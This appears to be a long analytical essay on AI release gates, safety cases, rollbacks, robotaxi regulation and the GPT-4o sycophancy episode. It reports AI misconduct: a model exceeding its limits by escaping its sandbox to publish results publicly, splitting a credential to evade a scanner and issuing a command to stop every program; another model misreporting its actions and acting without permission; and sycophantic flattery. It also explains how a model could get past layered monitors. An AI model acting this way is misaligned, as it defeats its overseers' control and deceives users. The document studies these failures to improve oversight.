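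### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She said it was also more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the interview and praises OpenAI for cancelling the release and doing so publicly.

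This is better evidence of a working gate than Astra's release, because outsiders can't distinguish a gate that approves every release from having no gate. The comparison with the previous model was also a sensible test. Both faults would matter most in an agent, since users can't correct its mistakes if they get a false account of what it did.

Cancelling the model was probably easier than some future decisions will be, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. Altman described the cancellation as a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. It would be harder to cancel a model that was much more profitable than its predecessor and whose failings mainly harmed third parties.

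### Research, internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the work into three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one.

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolated environments, without live internet access during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
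| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work | Alignment, controls built into the system, and monitoring whenever it uses tools |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI | Alignment and controls built into the system, with monitoring in most settings |

Reviewers have to judge whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. The move to internal deployment may increase the danger most. Employees can give the model access to the internet, their messages, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. A sandbox that worked during research then helps much less, so the evidence has to show that the model behaves well when it has real access.

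OpenAI says it may take these decisions to its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that a safety committee of the board can oversee them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations. The group therefore can't refuse a release itself, and the leaders who can are also responsible for the company's revenue.

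In an earlier case, OpenAI paused internal use of a model and restored it only after the model met certain requirements. In mid-2026 staff were using the model, which was designed to work alone for long periods. They told it to post some results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces where the scanner couldn't detect them.

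OpenAI paused internal use, turned these failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than had been caught before. OpenAI judged all the ones the monitor missed to be minor and gave staff limited access again.

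That was a reasonable gate for returning to use, but the replay covered only a small set of tasks where the company already knew what could go wrong. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day it found that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Until then it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but the attack came from an evaluation. A gate between research and internal use can't prevent harm that a model does during research, so a developer also needs a gate before it starts a dangerous test.

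### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to other industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

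Beyond reporting test results, someone has to explain why they add up to safety. For the agent that reads a customer's email, the main claim might be that a thousand customers can use it for a month with an acceptably low risk of confidential files reaching strangers. Three smaller claims could support it: the agent rarely tries to send such files, its permissions block most attempts, and a monitor catches most of the rest. Each claim needs evidence, and the developer should state what finding would prove it wrong.

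Suppose the agent tries to send a confidential file in one task in 10,000, its permissions fail to block one attempt in 100, and the monitor misses one in ten of those. If these failures are independent, a file leaks once in ten million tasks. But an agent that tries only when it has found a way around the permissions would succeed once in 100,000 tasks. If it could also hide from the monitor, the rate would be one in 10,000. OpenAI's long-running model did something similar when it found the scanner's blind spot. The safety case therefore has to include tests of all the protections together, against a model that is trying to get past them.

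Making a safety case takes a lot of work. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users or developer. The report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and covered nine representative routes to catastrophic harm in 60 pages. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. A company on that schedule must either reuse most of its previous safety case, and show that it still applies, or release models less often.

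OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines OpenAI published on 29 September cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They call for the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to give their approval, and for staff to record their disagreements beforehand. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process.

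thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but doubts they would be enough for much more capable systems. He wants the board and some technical staff to have a veto as well, so that the power to stop does not rest with one level of management. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. This would give a company many more warnings, since attempts are more common than successes.

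### Cruise

Robotaxi companies have longer experience of regulators deciding whether they can expand. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in part of San Francisco in 2022. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides across the city at any hour. The city's fire chief had objected that stalled robotaxis were getting in the way of her crews.

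Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet. Another agency had widened Cruise's access that same month, on much the same evidence. Neither agency had set a limit beforehand on how many blocked fire engines it would accept. Cruise kept expanding in other cities.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the crash for a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). The Cruise car's collision with her may have been hard to avoid, but a fault in its system caused the dragging.

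Cruise met officials the next day. Its staff played a video of the crash over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging, although they knew about it. Cruise later hired a law firm, which found no proof that the staff meant to deceive anyone but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide.

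In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the next month, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

The department had the authority to refuse, but it depended on Cruise for the evidence. A regulator should be able to get the raw video and sensor records itself. Concealing a fault can also harm a company much more than the fault itself. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, it would probably still have had to stop its cars while it fixed the software, but it would have had a better chance of getting permission to restart.

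### Waymo

Waymo has expanded its driverless ride service one city at a time. It opened the service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In a new city, it usually drives first with a specialist behind the wheel, then carries its own employees without one, and then opens to the public. This limits the number of people exposed to a local problem, such as an unfamiliar type of junction.

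*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's crashes up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in the same areas. It divides crashes by miles driven and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, with a plausible range of 39% to 99%. Waymo's later figures, for 127 million miles up to September 2025, show about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries and about 80% fewer with any injury.

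These are strong results, but Waymo employees wrote the comparison and chose the human benchmark. For injuries of any severity, they assume that police reports miss 32% of human crashes, which multiplies the human rate by about 1.5. Without that adjustment, an 80% reduction would be about 71%, which is still large. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo also analyzed insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer claims for injuries. Using claims avoids some problems with police reports, though Waymo took part in that study too.

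Philip Koopman, co-author of the paper on trust in self-driving cars, has argued that Waymo has not driven far enough to show that it causes fewer deaths. By the rule of three, it would need to drive about 275 million miles to show this, even if no one died. The comparison also covers only ordinary streets, so Waymo could not use it to show that its cars were safe on freeways when it began offering the public rides there in November 2025.

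Waymo has also recalled its software several times. In the United States, a recall can mean an update that fixes a safety defect, so the cars may be back in service quickly. In February 2024, the company recalled 444 cars after two of them hit the same towed pickup truck. It recalled 672 in June 2024 after a car hit a telephone pole, and about 1,200 in May 2025 over collisions with gates and chains.

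Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had recorded about 20 cases, some after Waymo thought it had fixed the software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo refused. A low overall crash rate was a weak reason to refuse, because it was little evidence of how safely the cars drove around children crossing in front of a bus. A company can restrict a deployment by time of day as well as by city, so Waymo could have suspended service during those hours and carried passengers for the rest of the day.

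### Government power over a release

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to release a model, but the US government became much more involved in 2026. In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking certain companies to voluntarily submit new models for government review before release.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early test of this arrangement. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report that Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI was milder in public, saying that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had shared information about who was taking part. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, treated this as the end of voluntary review.

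If Altman's description is accurate, officials could refuse a customer, and based on the public account, they may have known only the customer's name. OpenAI said it was still working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases, which suggests there were no settled criteria for approving a model or a customer. It also objected to making this approval the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and people defending computer networks. An approval process with published criteria and a deadline would answer part of that objection.

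The government acted more forcefully against Anthropic when it used export controls to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5. Export controls exist mainly to keep technology from foreign adversaries, but this suspension also cut off Americans who were using the model harmlessly. Customers had started to depend on the model by the time the order came, so a review before release would have disrupted them less.

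The European Commission has a clearer legal power under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets it ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Before making such a request, the Commission may discuss the problem with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. A company doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model.

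Courts can also stop a rollout. In September Florida's Attorney General asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until outsiders had approved its safeguards. thezvi was unsure whether the case had merit. A judge must decide such a request quickly, and the company holds most of the evidence, so a court order is a poor substitute for a gate that experts have designed in advance.

### Outside assessors

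OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations could make its evidence more credible. The company announced them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, and Transluce will check the quality of the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models might covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

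Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information from them, but it can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal, which gives readers some warning that evidence is missing.

Critics compare the programme with Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees can help assessors find problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also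 accused it of retreating from the promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. For a gate, that may be the most important question. An assessor could find that a test is excellent without learning whether managers ignored the result. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, should include information on how test results affect release decisions. All four organisations are there to examine and report, so someone else still has to say no.

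### Competition and revenue

Holding back a model is hardest when a rival is about to release a similar product. Suppose that delaying a model for a month would prevent an expected $2 billion of harm, of which the company would bear 5%, or $100 million. The delay would cost the company $300 million in profit, mostly because customers would go to competitors, and would cost users $500 million in lost benefits. Society would gain from the delay, but the company would be $200 million worse off. If every competitor had to meet the same standard, most customers would wait. The company's lost profit might then fall to $50 million, less than the $100 million of harm it would avoid, so the delay would be in its own interest.

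The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay from 30 November 2026 in which OpenAI makes a similar argument for shared standards. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable rules. As an example, it says that in September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access, at what it calls a real competitive cost.

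Since April 2025 OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This makes some sense because withholding a model does less good when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. A second dangerous model can also add to the risk, for example by being cheaper or easier to use.

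Pressure to expand can come from investors as well as rivals. Before its collision, Cruise had set a target of $1 billion in revenue for 2025, which it could reach only by expanding quickly. A board that wants the gate to work should avoid tying the pay of the person who controls it to a launch date or a sales target.

OpenAI proposes that laboratories show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass successive capability thresholds. The first test would be whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step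 reasoning.

The essay doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI, in a separate proposal, said international standards would not automatically create licences or mandatory reviews before release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Without outside checks, a company that holds back a model has to trust that its rivals are doing the same. Outsiders currently can't verify even the perplexity scores OpenAI publishes, because the company calculates them with internal code.

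## Rolling back and learning from failures

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it to the public. Stopping a system is harder once people are using it, and the harm continues until it is stopped. In the example of a chatbot with ten million users, a full launch caused 500 serious harms a week, or about 71 a day. If the company takes two days to notice the problem, one to decide what to do and one to restore the old version, about 285 harms occur in those four days. Restoring the old version in an hour instead of a day would prevent nearly 70 of them.

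### A rollback procedure

Before launch, the deployer should name the people who may stop the system, including at night and at weekends. One person on duty should be able to stop it alone, but restarting it should require a review. An unnecessary stop usually leaves users with a slightly worse product for a few hours, while delay in making a necessary one can injure people. Managers also must not punish people for raising false alarms.

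Engineers should keep the earlier version ready to run, together with its instructions, filters and tool settings, and practice switching back to it. The new version may have changed stored data, such as its notes about each user, in ways the old one can't handle. A hospital using its first AI tool has no earlier version to return to, so its staff must keep practicing how to work without the tool.

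The deployer should also decide in advance what will trigger action. The table gives some triggers for the invented chatbot.

| Trigger | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plausible range for hateful replies is above the limit | Engineer on duty | Restore the earlier version within an hour |
| A death that the chatbot may have contributed to | Head of safety | Stop adding users and start an investigation that day |
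| Two experienced testers separately report the same worrying behaviour | Head of safety | Stay at the current stage until someone has measured it |
| Monitoring stops working for an hour | Engineer on duty | Turn off any tools that are unsafe without monitoring |

After stopping the system, the deployer should tell the people affected what happened, when, and what they should check. If an agent sent files to the wrong addresses, the people affected include those whose files it sent. The deployer shouldn't wait for engineers to find the cause before notifying them.

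To find the cause of a failure, engineers need the faulty version and its records, so they should save both before rolling back. If the update combined five changes, testing every combination would take 32 versions. Engineers can instead build just five extra versions, each leaving out one change, though this can miss a fault that two of the changes each cause on their own.

The deployer then writes a test based on the failure, fixes the system, and restores access in steps, starting with a small group. The evidence from earlier stages came from the faulty version, so it isn't enough to justify going straight back to full release.

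### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

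The cause was in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI uses to refine its models. Several reward signals score each reply for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they probably weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

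A modest shift in the weights given to accuracy and approval can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If accuracy counts for 60%, the flattering reply does, 7.2 to 6.8.

The update did well in OpenAI's tests of mathematics, coding and general conversation. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their responses with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that these users preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back each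 day.

According to OpenAI, some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because the metrics looked good.

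A larger A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured approval and the fault was that the model's answers were geared toward winning approval. The chance that a small stage would reveal the problem (*q* in the two-period example) was close to zero no matter how many users it included, and only the testers were likely to increase that chance.

### Five days to undo it

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The company was right to use a fast partial fix while it prepared the slower complete one.

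According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI had expanded the release from a small test to all of them in two days. Limiting it to 1% of users for a week would have exposed about 5 million people, but the public complaints that revealed the fault might have taken longer to build up.

The rollback only partly solved the problem. It restored a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman soon wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept this version because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was in use too briefly to explain most of these cases, but the cases are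 a good reason to run any new test on each earlier version before choosing one to restore.

OpenAI promised to change its release process. It would add tests for sycophancy. It would also treat faults in a model's behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It might let volunteers try some updates first. And it would announce even small updates. It had not announced the April one because it expected the change to be subtle, so users couldn't easily tell why ChatGPT had started praising them.

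Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first explanation thin but compared the fuller one to a good report on a service outage. The failure was still avoidable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models has a whole section against sycophancy. Before release, OpenAI did not check whether the model followed that section, although Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

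The pressure behind the April decision also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A promise to block launches based on testers' judgement is hard to keep if managers have to meet a target like that.

### Whether later models flatter less

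In the system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reports that GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. It also reports that in early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

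Every model tested in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave users more reasons for their views than against them. Sycophancy did not fall on average among models released since 2024, and its slight rise could be due to chance. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found they were often sycophantic by default. OpenAI seems to have removed the extreme flattery of April 2025, but a milder form remains common in many companies' models.

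Sycophancy has causes other than approval ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of open models from before, during and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the models rarely abandoned an answer because a user objected, but every fine-tuned version sometimes did. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that models began validating users much more during supervised fine-tuning, when they learn to imitate example replies. This stage usually comes before any training on people's preferences. A developer that removed only the thumbs-up signal would probably still have a model that flatters people.

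### OpenAI's long-running model

A better example of limited deployment is the model that OpenAI paused in mid-2026 after it got around restrictions during internal use. The model had recently disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, so pausing it meant giving up a valuable tool.

The company's existing tests had missed the problem because they suited models that stop sooner. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction. This one often kept trying, and over a longer run than a short test allows, a series of steps that each looked acceptable could end in something nobody would have approved.

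When OpenAI restored limited access with the new tests and monitoring in place, it also gave staff a better view of what the model was doing. If the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews the actions and may let the model continue. This is convenient for false alarms, but a user who badly wants the result isn't the best judge, so someone else should approve the more serious cases. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since been reducing needless interruptions. Each adjustment can let more bad actions through, so it needs testing too.

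All the evidence that the new safeguards work comes from OpenAI, which chose the incidents it described. When the company replayed earlier tasks, the model did not always attempt the same bad action again, which makes the result harder to interpret. One missed action that OpenAI judged minor was a command to shut down every program the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out. A reviewer should rate such an action by what it would have done if it had worked. OpenAI also reports no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after access returned, but it doesn't give the number of sessions, so outsiders can't use the rule of three to work out how much this proves.

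The model's actions affected outsiders even at this stage. The work it published without permission was an entry in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This did little harm, since the other contestants gained a useful method. But if the model had published someone's medical records, other people would likewise have seen them before OpenAI took them down.

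### Turning an incident into a test

To turn a failure into a test, engineers first recreate the situation and check that the faulty version fails. If that version passes, the test is probably missing whatever caused the problem. They then repeat the test many times, because a model may respond differently each time. If a fault occurs in 5% of attempts, 20 attempts will miss it 36% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 60 attempts.

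The engineers should also write variations of the failed case. For the flattery problem, these might include bad business plans, weak poems and unwise decisions about medication, from users who are cheerful, angry or frightened. If they write 40 variations, they could use 20 to correct the model and hold back the other 20 to test it at the end. A model that does well on the first 20 and badly on the rest has mostly learned the examples it was corrected on.

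Some of the tests should check for the opposite fault. In *FIGS*, an instruction to put accuracy first made all eight models less sycophantic. But in conversations designed to test for coldness, it also raised the share of cold replies from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A test for flattery should therefore include a few excellent business plans and some users who need sympathy, so that a model can't pass by criticising everyone.

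OpenAI says that improving its long-running model on tests made from real incidents also led to safer behaviour in use. This is encouraging, but incidents show only the faults that someone has noticed, so a company that adds a test after each failure may still have no test for the next one.

### When feedback misleads

After the April update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users tire of flattery or see the results of bad advice. But someone who depends on a chatbot may report being satisfied for years. The company could also ask users, a month after they got advice, whether they followed it and how it turned out, and have experts rate replies without knowing which version produced them.

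Feedback can also make a useless correction look successful, because teams tend to change a system just after an unusually bad week, and the following week is likely to be better even if the change had no effect. If the fault is mild enough, keeping a comparison group on the previous version for another week would show whether the correction helped.

A system can also change the data that people later use to judge it. Suppose a hospital's sepsis tool warns about 60 patients who would otherwise develop sepsis, and early treatment prevents it in 20 of them. The records will show 20 false alerts, although all 60 were correct. A new model trained on these records would learn that patients like those 20 are at low risk, and might stop warning about them. To avoid this, the hospital has to record what staff did after each alert and take the treatment into account.

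People who dislike flattery may stop using a chatbot that flatters them, so its ratings increasingly come from people who enjoy it. Those who stay may also get used to constant agreement and rate a franker model lower. VentureBeat describes one critic's view that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that it shaped them into opposing its retirement. If he is right, their protests are poor evidence that the model was good for them. But people who had simply lost a useful product could protest in the same way, so a company can't dismiss the protests on that ground alone.

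### Customers who build on a model

A developer that has kept a model's weights private can still withdraw the model, but doing so may stop thousands of business customers' products from working. A bank might have spent months writing instructions for one model, fine-tuning it and checking its answers, and a more capable replacement could still fail those checks.

OpenAI publishes a schedule of models that it will remove from its API. On 1 October 2026, for example, it announced that GPT-5.1 would shut down on 1 April 2027 and recommended a replacement. Customers' fine-tuned versions shut down on the same date as their base model. Six months is enough for a silent trial of the replacement if the customer starts promptly. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets organisations turn some older models back on for a limited period.

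These arrangements suit planned retirements, but in an emergency the customer may get an hour's notice or none. A customer that runs an important service should therefore keep a second model, preferably from another company, that has already passed its tests, or a way to do the work without AI. It should also ask the developer in advance which version it would get after a rollback.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

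On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the old model. Thousands protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people had named their chatbot and wrote about its removal as a death. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts, which suggests that the way OpenAI removed the model added to the anger. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how most users felt.

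*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) draws on research into AI companions to interpret the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) studied 61,846 posts over eight months and found both emotional reasons and arguments about whether the replacement was adequate. The same user could have both, such as a writer who was sad about the change and whose drafts also got worse.

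Restoring the model also had risks. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a suit by the family of Austin Gordon, who had become deeply attached to GPT-4o. The family says that he stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 arrived, returned when OpenAI brought the old model back, and later died by suicide. These are allegations, and one case can't show how restoring the model affected users in general, some of whom credit GPT-4o with saving their lives.

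In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch emotional or sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had selected. This partially withdrew GPT-4o from the conversations where it seemed most dangerous. Users attached to GPT-4o valued those conversations most, so the switching gave them another grievance.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and the share was low partly because OpenAI offered the model only to subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of another reason, that OpenAI officials had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. If so, OpenAI should have told users,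 who might have wanted to know about these concerns with a model they relied on.

Two weeks was short notice for a planned retirement. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recommends at least several months' notice unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Lai suggests archives, temporary access to the old model, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new one. But if a model is harming some of the people most attached to it, keeping it available longer prolongs the harm. In that case, the company could close the model to new users at once, limit long sessions, and offer existing users human support while they move to another model.

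Rolling back a model would also be easier if deployers avoided making it so hard to give up. A deployer can measure users' attachment during the early stages and treat a rapid rise as a reason to pause the rollout, since withdrawing the model from a thousand attached users is much easier than withdrawing it from a million.

Eight months after the retirement, some supporters were still campaigning. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a proposal from October that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, so that people could keep the model without the company having to run it. That would end the dispute over access, but OpenAI could no longer protect the people the model harms.
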